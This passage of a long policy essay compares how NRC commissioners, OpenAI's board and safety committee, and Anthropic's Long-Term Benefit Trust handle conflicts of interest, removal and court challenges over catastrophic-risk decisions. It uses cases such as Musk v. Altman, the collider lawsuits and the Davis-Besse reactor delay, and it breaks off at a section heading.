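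Stock exchanges instead test whether a director is independent of the company's managers. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors. Directors do not count as independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years, or if they run a business whose payments to the company exceed 5% of the company's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. Owning shares does not disqualify a director. A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from some of Nasdaq's independence rules. Anthropic qualifies through an arrangement meant to keep its board independent, and it uses the exemption on nominations. Controlled companies may also do without an independent majority and an independent pay committee, but they must still have an independent audit committee.

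### Overlapping boards and customers at OpenAI

OpenAI has agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that most members of its operating company's board will be independent. However, as Not For Private Gain points out, that board decides for itself whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Since the restructuring, OpenAI has appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both its boards. OpenAI profiles both banks as customers on its website.

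Both men would probably pass Nasdaq's test. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, a customer would have to pay it more than $1.5 billion before the customer's chief executive failed the test. A bank's chief executive might want a powerful model early and on good terms, but would also have reason to worry about its release, because banks are obvious targets for anyone who uses such a model to break into computer systems.

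The overlap between OpenAI's two boards matters more. The agreements require directors who sit on both to take yearly training on their duties to each. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when those duties have conflicted, what the directors did about it, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. Training can teach directors to notice a conflict, but it doesn't provide someone else to decide in their place.

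Even someone who sits only on the Foundation's board serves an organisation whose shares in OpenAI were worth close to $200 billion in September, according to Not For Private Gain. If section 208 applied, it would treat that stake as each director's own interest and keep all of them out of release decisions. That would be perverse, since the Foundation exists partly to control the company. Its gains are also meant for charity, so they are less corrupting than a personal fortune. But the Foundation can make larger grants when OpenAI is worth more, which gives its directors a respectable reason to approve a profitable release.

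When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October. Paul Christiano's appointment later in September met that requirement and put a researcher who takes catastrophic risk seriously on the committee. The other nine directors still sat on both boards. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation did not announce whether he kept any shares from that time.

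Christiano's two roles show how differently the law treats public and private deciders. If he is a federal employee in his other post, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, section 208 treats the Foundation's finances as his own because he is one of its directors, and he could commit a crime by advising the government on a matter that affects OpenAI. His promised recusal from all model evaluations goes somewhat further than the law requires, and deprives the Center of one of its best-qualified evaluators. Section 208 does not apply to his work on the SSC, where he helps decide whether a model is safe to release.

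### From Anthropic's trust to its management

The LTBT's trustees have much weaker financial conflicts of interest than OpenAI's or Anthropic's directors. When the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's prospectus is worded slightly more cautiously. Ortutay quotes a passage that describes the arrangements as designed to "minimize" the trustees' exposure to Anthropic's financial performance.

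Indirect interests are harder to exclude. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that will give money to charitable organisations. Two of the four trustees, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, run nonprofits. There is no sign that the fund has promised either of them anything. But a federal official in their position would have to treat the nonprofit's financial interests as their own, and a grant application from the nonprofit would be enough to raise the question of a conflict of interest.

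A future job can also be a financial interest. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust on 21 January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). As a trustee, he had a role in choosing the directors who oversee Anthropic's management. In August he left to join that management as the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn.

Cuéllar may have acted properly, and an NRC commissioner could lawfully make the same kind of move. But the commissioner would have to report the job talks within three working days and stay out of any matter affecting the future employer. Anthropic has not said when its talks with Cuéllar began or whether he stepped back from the trust's work during them, though it could settle both questions by publishing the dates. His new post probably also comes with the equity he could not hold as a trustee.

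Evidence from government suggests that such moves do not always make overseers soft. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and three colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had generally pursued cases more aggressively than their colleagues, perhaps to show off their skill. The pattern seemed to reverse among lawyers based in Washington. Outsiders could measure this because the results of enforcement cases are public. The LTBT's advice to Anthropic is private, so a trustee who hoped for a job there would gain no public credit for being tough.

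### Presidents and agency heads

Someone with no financial interest in a decision can still give in to pressure from whoever can dismiss them. Congress tried to prevent this at many agencies by letting the President remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. In his letters, he said that keeping them would not fit his administration's priorities.

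On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone else who exercises it. The FTC makes binding rules, penalises companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court, all of which the Court considered executive. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal.

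The Court decided only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which are now legally vulnerable. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the dissenting justices listed the NRC among these agencies. The NRC issues licences and binding rules, so a court would probably treat it like the FTC. Trump had already dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

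The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, five justices let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office for now, refusing to suspend a lower court's order because the government was unlikely to win. Trump had tried to dismiss her over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Congressional Research Service describes the Court as upholding the governors' protection, but DLA Piper more accurately calls the ruling interim. The President may try again after giving Cook notice and a chance to respond, and the courts have yet to decide whether the allegation is sufficient cause. The majority relied on the long US tradition of independent central banking, which a new AI regulator could not claim.

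Roberts argues partly from accountability, since voters can't remove a commissioner who makes a terrible decision but can remove a President who keeps that commissioner in office. This check works best when the harm appears before the next election. A President gets credit for a new reactor or a popular AI model straight away, while a disaster may come years later, so a regulator who wants more tests may now risk their job. Section 208 does not apply to the President, who can dismiss the regulator and may have investments that the regulator could not keep.

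Congress can still make an agency harder for one person to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or a supermajority vote. On an evenly balanced commission, a supermajority would need a vote from the other party. Either rule could slow the agency or stop it from acting. At a body that licenses dangerous models, a deadlock would keep a model off the market if it needs a licence before release, but would let it be released if it is lawful until the agency acts.

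The governments that nominate the European Commission's members cannot recall them. The Commission's president can make a member resign, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

No outsider votes on whether the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) stay. But when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the trust gained power.

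People who read the company's charter did not find this provision there. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on an earlier version, concluded that the trust's special Class T stock would last, and Anthropic could not take away its powers, until the trust chose to convert it. loops, who read the version of September 2026, found that conversion needed the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Both readings fit Anthropic's description if the override is in the separate trust agreement, as loops inferred. The charter would then protect the stock, and the trust agreement would set the terms on which the trustees hold it.

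The stock market listing changed who has the votes. The co-founders' Class F share gives them a majority but not a supermajority. Anthropic also created Class E stock, which gives its other employees votes "only on certain limited matters". In September, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described the employees' votes as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. After the filing, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) described them as votes on specified protections. That fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

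That is the best-supported answer, and it suggests that the founders can't override the trust alone. Neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the prospectus's cover page gives the percentage of votes an override needs. It could be checked in the trust agreement and the prospectus's description of Anthropic's capital stock. The percentage matters because a worried minority of employees could block an override that needed 85% of their votes, whereas a simple majority would be easy to get on a popular issue.

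Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, so they may guard the trust better than investors would. But they also tend to own stock and to work for the managers the trust is meant to check. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal, many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Unlike Anthropic's employees, they had no formal vote.

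The founders' power can lapse. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. The trust's Class T share has no end date. Anthropic has planned for the case where Class T falls into the wrong hands. KSL reports that the directors would then still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

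The trust can also lose influence without anyone overriding it. Jay Kreps, a software executive the trust had elected to Anthropic's board, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled his seat by early October. That left the trust and the stockholders with equal numbers of directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have ended this situation by electing a director.

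### Three deciders, five questions

Suppose an NRC commissioner is about to vote on a reactor licence, an SSC member is about to review a model's release, and an LTBT trustee is about to help choose a director. Each has a spouse who has just inherited $20,000 of shares in the company concerned, and next month the company will offer each decider a job.

| Question | NRC commissioner | SSC member | LTBT trustee |
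|---|---|---|---|
| Can the family keep the shares? | No, if the company is on the NRC's list | Depends on the Foundation's conflict policy | The trustee may hold no equity; a spouse's shares depend on the trust's terms |
| Can outsiders check? | Yes, in public financial reports | Partly; the Foundation's tax return lists directors' pay and certain dealings with it, but not their investments | No public report of trustees' finances |
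| Who enforces the rule? | Ethics officials and, for crimes, federal prosecutors | Fellow directors, with state attorneys general behind them | Fellow trustees, under the trust agreement |
| What if the company offers a job? | Must report talks and step aside; after leaving, can't lobby the NRC for a year | Depends on the Foundation's policy | Depends on the trust's terms; Cuéllar took one |
| Who can end their role? | The President, probably for any reason | The Foundation's board | Fellow trustees, at the yearly election; founders and employees could change the trust itself |

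The commissioner faces the strictest financial rules and has the least secure post. The commissioner risks prosecution for voting on the licence if the spouse does not sell. Even if the commissioner sells and declines the job, the President can probably dismiss them immediately after a vote against a reactor that the President wants.

The SSC member's position depends on colleagues. The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to have conflict of interest policies, but in a dispute over the shares the member would answer to the Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the company. The same people could remove the member after the committee imposed an unwelcome delay. Oversight by the two attorneys general gives the member some protection, but only if they learn the reason for the removal.

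The trustee is the hardest of the three to dismiss mid-term and has no shares to lose. The main threat to the trustee's independence is the job offer, because it comes from the managers whose board the trustee helps to choose. Even if the trustee turns it down and elects a sceptical director, the founders could ask the employees to help them change the trust. Each founder would have about $21 billion at stake in that vote, and no conflict rule in Delaware's corporation law would require them to abstain.

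## Can anyone challenge the decision in court?

The people who can overrule Anthropic's trustees, or remove a member of OpenAI's safety committee, are nearly all insiders. Outsiders have more power to challenge a US agency, because they can ask a court to overturn its decision. The court considers several questions in order: whether the challenger has standing (the right to sue), whether the decision is final, what the agency's record shows, whether the decision was reasonable and what remedy to order. Suits over small chances of disaster often fail on standing, before a judge has considered the danger.

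### Who can sue an agency, and when

To sue in federal court, a challenger must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Supreme Court requires a future injury to be "certainly impending", or at least a substantial risk. That test is hard to meet with a tiny chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, so challengers look for a smaller, more certain injury. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged a law that capped the industry's liability for an accident. The Court let them sue because the plants would warm two nearby lakes, and it did not decide whether the risk of an accident would have been enough. It then upheld the cap.

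An estimate of how many people a decision will harm can also help a group get into court. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group's expert estimated that two to four of its nearly half a million members would get skin cancer because of the rule. No one has a comparable estimate for the release of an AI model.

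Some statutes also require a challenger to have been a "party" to the agency's proceeding. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a company to store spent reactor fuel above ground in western Texas. The state had commented on the environmental review, and Fasken, a landowner in the region's oilfields, had asked for a hearing and been refused. A federal appeals court threw out the licence, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The majority held that neither Texas nor Fasken was a party to the licensing, so neither could challenge the result. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that they had taken part as fully as the NRC allowed. Fasken could contest the NRC's refusal to admit it, and had done so without success. An agency that decides who may join a hearing therefore also has a large say in who can sue afterwards.

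The agency must also have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences. A report on a model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would fail this test, because the Center cannot order anyone to do anything. An agency's failure to act is even harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners challenged the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to stop states from using unapproved drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. If the Federal Trade Commission dropped its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, an outsider probably could not challenge that decision in court.

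### The record, the test and the remedy

A judge normally looks only at the documents the agency had when it decided. Challengers can't question officials under oath or call a new expert without a special reason, such as strong evidence of bad faith. Anyone who thinks a reactor design is unsafe therefore needs to submit the evidence to the agency during the comment period or the hearing.

The judge then asks whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", the test the Supreme Court applied to the seatbelt rule in *State Farm*. On the meaning of a statute, judges have had to reach their own view since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). On technical facts they still defer. If the challengers win, or look likely to, the court has three main remedies:

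| Remedy | What it does | Difficulty when a disaster is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Suspends the decision while the case continues | The challenger must show a strong case and irreparable harm in the meantime |
| Injunction | Orders an agency or company to do something or to stop | Irreparable harm must be likely, and a mere possibility is not enough (*Winter v. NRDC*, 2008) |
| Setting aside | Cancels the decision and sends it back to the agency | The court may leave the decision in force while the agency repairs its reasons |

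The rule from *Winter*, a case about naval sonar and whales, is a serious obstacle because challengers seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is a very bad risk, but the deaths are unlikely. Challengers have a better chance if they argue that the agency skipped a required step, since a court can set a decision aside for that without finding that disaster is likely.

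Challengers who win in court often get less change than they hoped for. In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied a large sample of federal appeals court rulings on agency decisions and followed up the decisions that the courts had sent back. Challengers eventually got major changes in about 40% of these cases. In the rest, the agency mostly reached much the same result again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after *Chenery*. That is still a worthwhile chance of change for anyone endangered by a bad decision. The figure also leaves out decisions that officials improved, or never made, because they expected a lawsuit.

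### How judges treat grave risks

In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with engineered bacteria. The scientists had removed a gene that helps ice form and hoped the altered bacteria would protect crops from frost. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions.

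In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the appeals court in Washington stopped the experiment, which would have sprayed bacteria on plants. Judge Skelly Wright found that NIH had hardly considered whether the bacteria might spread, beyond a brief remark that few would travel and those few would struggle to survive. He did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. Before the experiment could go ahead, NIH had to prepare at least an environmental assessment, a short study that shows whether a longer one is needed. The scientists sprayed their plants in 1987, after further reviews and local opposition, and found no sign of harm.

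The NRC had fared much better two years earlier, in a case about the reactor fuel rule that the Supreme Court had already considered in *Vermont Yankee*. The rule assumed, for licensing purposes, that waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent storage site existed, and the United States still has none for spent reactor fuel. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". She also noted that the NRC had openly discussed the uncertainty and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the rule to offset this one.

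The two rulings are consistent. NIH lost because it had not examined an obvious danger, while the NRC won because it had examined one and explained what it did not know. An agency could therefore be badly wrong about a catastrophe and still win, if its staff had examined the risk and put their reasoning in writing. The Supreme Court has since moved further in the agencies' favour. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, it told judges to give agencies substantial deference over environmental studies.

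No court weighed the evidence in the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the machine under the French-Swiss border to smash protons together at record energies. A few critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) traces their attempts to stop it. CERN's treaty immunity blocked a Swiss suit. A German suit tried to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation. The European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

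In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy without a lawyer, arguing that the American contribution to the collider required an environmental study. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the government's part in the collider was too small for the environmental statute to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because it considered Wagner's fear too speculative to give him standing. It added that the United States did not control the collider, so an American study could not have prevented the harm he feared.

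### Can a judge assess a risk without knowing the science?

Johnson thought that courts should be able to hear such a case, but that their usual tools would fail. Judges cannot check the physics, and every expert has a stake, either a career in the field or a fear of dying. Under the Supreme Court's rules on scientific evidence, judges consider whether a theory is testable, but here a test would risk causing the catastrophe.

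Cost-benefit analysis did not help either, because the result depended almost entirely on the numbers someone chose to put in. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had applied it to an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and the risk at one in 10 million a year, and suggested that the experiment might not be worth running. Johnson swapped some of Posner's guesses for equally defensible ones, including a lower value for each life, and calculated a gain of $1.1 billion. He then valued each life at $5 million, a standard figure from studies of dangerous jobs. That raised the cost of extinction to $30 quadrillion and, on Posner's odds, the expected loss over ten years to about $30 billion.

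His alternative was for judges to ask how likely it is that the scientists have made a mistake. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that had damaged the wing. Judges have long experience of weighing that kind of evidence. Johnson sorted the possible errors into four groups, and the last column applies each to the release of an AI model:

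| Source of error | What a judge would examine | Question about an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Defective theory | How new the science is, and how often the field has reversed itself | How well have tests before release predicted what earlier models did afterwards? |
| Faulty work | Miscalculations, bad data, weak assumptions | Has anyone outside the company repeated the tests? |
| Credulity and neglect | Groupthink and the treatment of warnings | What did managers do when staff reported earlier incidents? |
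| Bias and influence | Self-interest and ambition | Did the people who approved the release own shares? |

He also found a precedent for stopping an activity because of a risk alone, which American courts rarely do. During the Second World War, a railway in Kentucky asked a court to stop a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused because he thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed him in *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

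Johnson's method could condemn safe projects along with dangerous ones. His questions look for new theory, complicated calculations and ambitious people, which are found in nearly every large scientific project. His own preliminary answers looked bad for CERN, yet the collider has run for years without the disaster its critics feared. Johnson anticipated this objection and argued that years of safe running can't prove the next run safe. But a judge who looked only at the scientists' motives and habits would miss some of the strongest evidence for CERN, which was physical. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years.

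Johnson admitted another danger, that frivolous objectors could use the courts to halt any science too complicated for a layperson to understand. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view when it rejected the German suit in 2010. It reasoned that if the size of a feared disaster were enough, people could stop any research they disliked by inventing a suitable warning.

These objections are much weaker if the judge orders an independent review instead of banning the project, as Wright in effect did when he sent NIH back to study the bacteria. The method also suits AI companies better than colliders, because the companies' failures are often easy to understand. A judge doesn't need to know computer science to see why it matters that, as OpenAI admitted, its monitors were not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

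### Who can sue over a mission board's decision

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) promise to consider the people they affect, but Delaware's statute expressly provides that the promise gives directors no duty to those people. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. On the day they sue, they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, for a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

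Listing made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, the 2% rule would have required roughly 340 million shares, worth about $30 billion and more than any one founder owns. The $2 million threshold required 22,495 shares, so a hundred people with about $20,000 of shares each could now bring a suit together.

Winning would be much harder, because the statute protects most informed and disinterested decisions. No Delaware court appears to have enforced the balancing duty. Even so, a suit that survived a motion to dismiss could force the company to hand over internal documents.

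OpenAI has no listed shares, so the 2% rule applies there. The main holders are the Foundation and large investors such as Microsoft, and the investors have little reason to stop a profitable release. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is more hopeful. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he argues that a suit accusing the company of putting profit before safety is now more likely to succeed, because the company's charter puts the mission first on safety. That is a good point about the merits, but a stockholder would still have to be willing to sue.

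State attorneys general have the widest powers over OpenAI. They can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect its charitable purpose. As 80,000 Hours explains, they can also sue over breaches of the agreements they made when the company restructured. Those agreements entitle them to two meetings a year with the nonprofit's board, four a year with senior staff, and 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight, so they are more likely than any stockholder to learn about a problem in time. But an attorney general is usually an elected politician with a limited budget, and nobody can compel one to sue.

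Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no comparable supervisor, because it is not a charity. The lawyers who designed it wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that it serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The lawyers did not give these thresholds in 2023, but the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October should contain them. This is an odd choice of enforcers, since the trustees are supposed to restrain the company and its investors. If the trustees failed to replace a reckless director, only the company and those stockholders could go to court, and they would have the least reason to.

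### Musk v. Altman

A major recent test of who can sue over an AI company's mission began in August 2024, when Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk had given the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust requiring OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and keep its work open source, and that the defendants had broken both conditions and enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted the $150 billion paid into a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (Washington Examiner) adds that he sought Altman's removal from the board.

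Musk had standing to sue OpenAI only if a trust existed, as Fortune (2025) explained. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Fortune also quoted Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, who thought that a donor without a binding contract could not stop a nonprofit from converting to a for-profit.

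Judge Gonzalez Rogers settled the question of standing, at least for the trial, in January 2026. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) traces how California widened the right to enforce a charity's promises. Until 1964, only the state's attorney general could sue to enforce them. The California Supreme Court then extended that right to trustees and others with a "special interest" in the charity, partly because the attorney general could not practically watch every charity, but it still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public. The 1959 edition of a leading summary of American trust law excluded donors, but the 2012 edition, which the judge followed, includes anyone who set up the trust.

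OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest, because most of the money went through donor-advised funds. These are accounts run by firms such as Fidelity, which own the money once the donor has paid it in. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this too, noting that otherwise many charitable gifts would have no one to enforce them. She left the question of whether Musk had attached his two conditions for the trial.

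The trial never answered that. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form. Musk had argued that OpenAI changed gradually, and that he could not have understood how much it had changed until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent him the proposed terms of its for-profit arm in August 2018. Musk said he would appeal.

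A time limit of a few years for suing works better for a broken contract than for a slow departure from a mission. The first changes may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the departure is obvious, the deadline may have passed.

The January ruling is a modest gain for accountability. It does not bind other courts, and it helps only people who gave money for a stated purpose. Donors also enforce their own conditions, which may not make anyone safer. For example, a requirement to keep its models open source would make it harder for OpenAI to withhold a dangerous one. The suit did bring out information that no other outsider had obtained. Zico Kolter testified at the trial about the safety committee's two formal delays, and the trial also revealed Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

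### A hospital in Nairobi

Suppose a hospital manager in Nairobi learns that an American company is about to release a model like Astra. She has good reason to think that criminals will use it to break into the hospital's systems, and she wants a court to stop the release until someone has checked the safeguards.

She has no agency decision to challenge in the United States, because no agency approves models. If Congress created a licensing agency, her nationality alone would not keep her out of court, since the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) protects any "person" whom an agency's decision harms. She would still have to show that an attack on her hospital was imminent, and she might also need to have joined the licensing proceeding as a party. Models have no equivalent of the 50-mile radius that the NRC uses for reactors, so a licensing statute would need to define who counts as a neighbour.

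The European Commission makes binding decisions about AI models, but outsiders who challenge one in the EU courts must usually show that it concerns them individually. Families from several countries, including Kenya and Fiji, tried to challenge the EU's climate targets as too weak. The Court of Justice turned them away in *Carvalho* (2021) because climate change affects everyone in one way or another and the targets did not single them out. A hospital that shares its danger with thousands of others would be turned away for the same reason. The AI Act gives businesses that build products on a model a formal right to complain, but this does not help an outsider who doesn't run such a business.

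If the company is Anthropic, she could buy shares and look for enough other stockholders to reach $2 million. Together they could ask a Delaware court to find that the directors had struck the balance unlawfully, citing the hospital's danger as evidence. If the company is OpenAI, she cannot buy shares on an exchange, and a 2% stake would be far beyond her means. She could bring a challenge through the LTBT only if she belonged to one of the qualifying groups of stockholders.

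She could write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI. Its mission is to benefit all of humanity, which makes her one of the Foundation's beneficiaries. But courts seldom let beneficiaries sue unless they form a small and definite group. Judges in Washington, DC, once let poor elderly widows sue over a charitable home in Georgetown that was meant to house them. California's attorney general can also give a private person permission to sue a charity in the state's place (relator status). Relator status is probably her best chance against OpenAI, although she would need the attorney general's consent and a lawyer willing to take the case.

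She could also sue the company directly in California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The company has no immunity like CERN's. She would ask for an injunction against a risk, relying on cases like the Kentucky landslide. The railway in that case could identify the mountain, the mine and the track at risk, but she would have to predict that an unknown criminal would choose her hospital and succeed because of this model. If she called the release a public nuisance, she would need an injury different in kind from everyone else's.

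A Kenyan court might be more sympathetic. Johnson similarly asked whether a court in Hawaii could hear a case against CERN merely because the predicted disaster would destroy Hawaii, and he thought there were strong arguments that it should. But California's statute on foreign judgments covers awards of money, not orders to stop doing something, so the company could probably ignore a Kenyan injunction unless it had staff or assets in Kenya.

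After an attack, she would have standing to sue for the damage in almost any court. She would then have to prove that the criminals had used this model, that the company had been careless in releasing it, and that the criminals' own choice to attack did not relieve the company of responsibility.

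## Four decisions with catastrophic stakes, compared

A decision can meet one duty and fail the others, so this section compares whole decisions on the same points: whether the deciders wrote down their reasons, whom they heard, whether outsiders could see the records, who stood to gain, whether a court could act, and what exposed the weakness and when. The answers differ greatly across the four cases, which are an NRC decision about a reactor in Ohio, a laboratory's review of its own particle collider, a health department panel's approval of bird-flu experiments, and the tests at OpenAI that ended in the attack on Hugging Face.

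### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

In 2001 a company called FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant near Toledo, Ohio. A steel lid 6 inches thick covers the reactor, and 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through it. Early that year, operators of similar reactors found cracks in their nozzles. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure inside could shoot the nozzle out and drain the reactor's cooling water. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy would have to shut the reactor down to inspect the nozzles, and wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002.

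By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 plants most at risk that had neither inspected its nozzles nor agreed with the NRC on a date to do so. All six other reactors of the same make had cracked nozzles. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, and the agency's lawyers had no legal objection. The director of reactor regulation wrote that the agency could not assure adequate protection of the public without an inspection. The draft went to the five commissioners on 21 November.

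The NRC never issued the order. Its inspector general reconstructed the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On 27 November a senior manager phoned FirstEnergy's president and asked what the company could do to persuade the agency to hold back the order. That afternoon the company offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then and take several other precautions. It made its case at a public meeting the next day. Between 12 and 16 NRC staff then met in private and voted twice. A manager first asked whether to accept the offer, and three people voted for the shutdown order instead. The manager then asked only whether a nozzle was likely to fail before 16 February, and nobody thought so. The director dropped the order the following day.

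The two votes put the burden of proof in different places. The draft order rested on a lack of assurance that the plant was safe, while in the second vote staff were asked whether they expected an accident. The inspector general found that staff had come to want absolute proof of a fault before closing a plant, although the rules required only a lack of "reasonable assurance". Staff could not get that proof while the reactor was running.

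Nobody recorded who attended the private meeting, how they voted or why. The NRC promised FirstEnergy a written explanation in December 2001 and sent it a year later, calling the delay an "oversight". GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the explanation did not show how the plant had met the agency's five safety principles, such as keeping adequate safety margins, and GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a report by critics of the agency, reproduces a slide that NRC staff showed the commissioners' aides two days after the votes, in which the staff judged that the plant probably failed most of the five principles.

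The missing record also left a dispute about motive unsettled. The inspector general concluded that the delay was "in large part" meant to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the commissioners unanimously rejected this conclusion, because staff had considered cost only after satisfying themselves about safety. GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute either view.

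Some officials had also worried about having to defend an order in court, but FirstEnergy's president told the inspector general that he would have closed the plant after a phone call if NRC staff had remained unconvinced.

FirstEnergy had the most to lose from a shutdown and supplied much of the evidence. In a 2006 settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Only FirstEnergy and the NRC took part in the negotiations over the delay. An outsider who wanted a shutdown could have petitioned the NRC, but under *Heckler v. Chaney* a court would probably not have reviewed a refusal.

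### The calculation that left out corrosion

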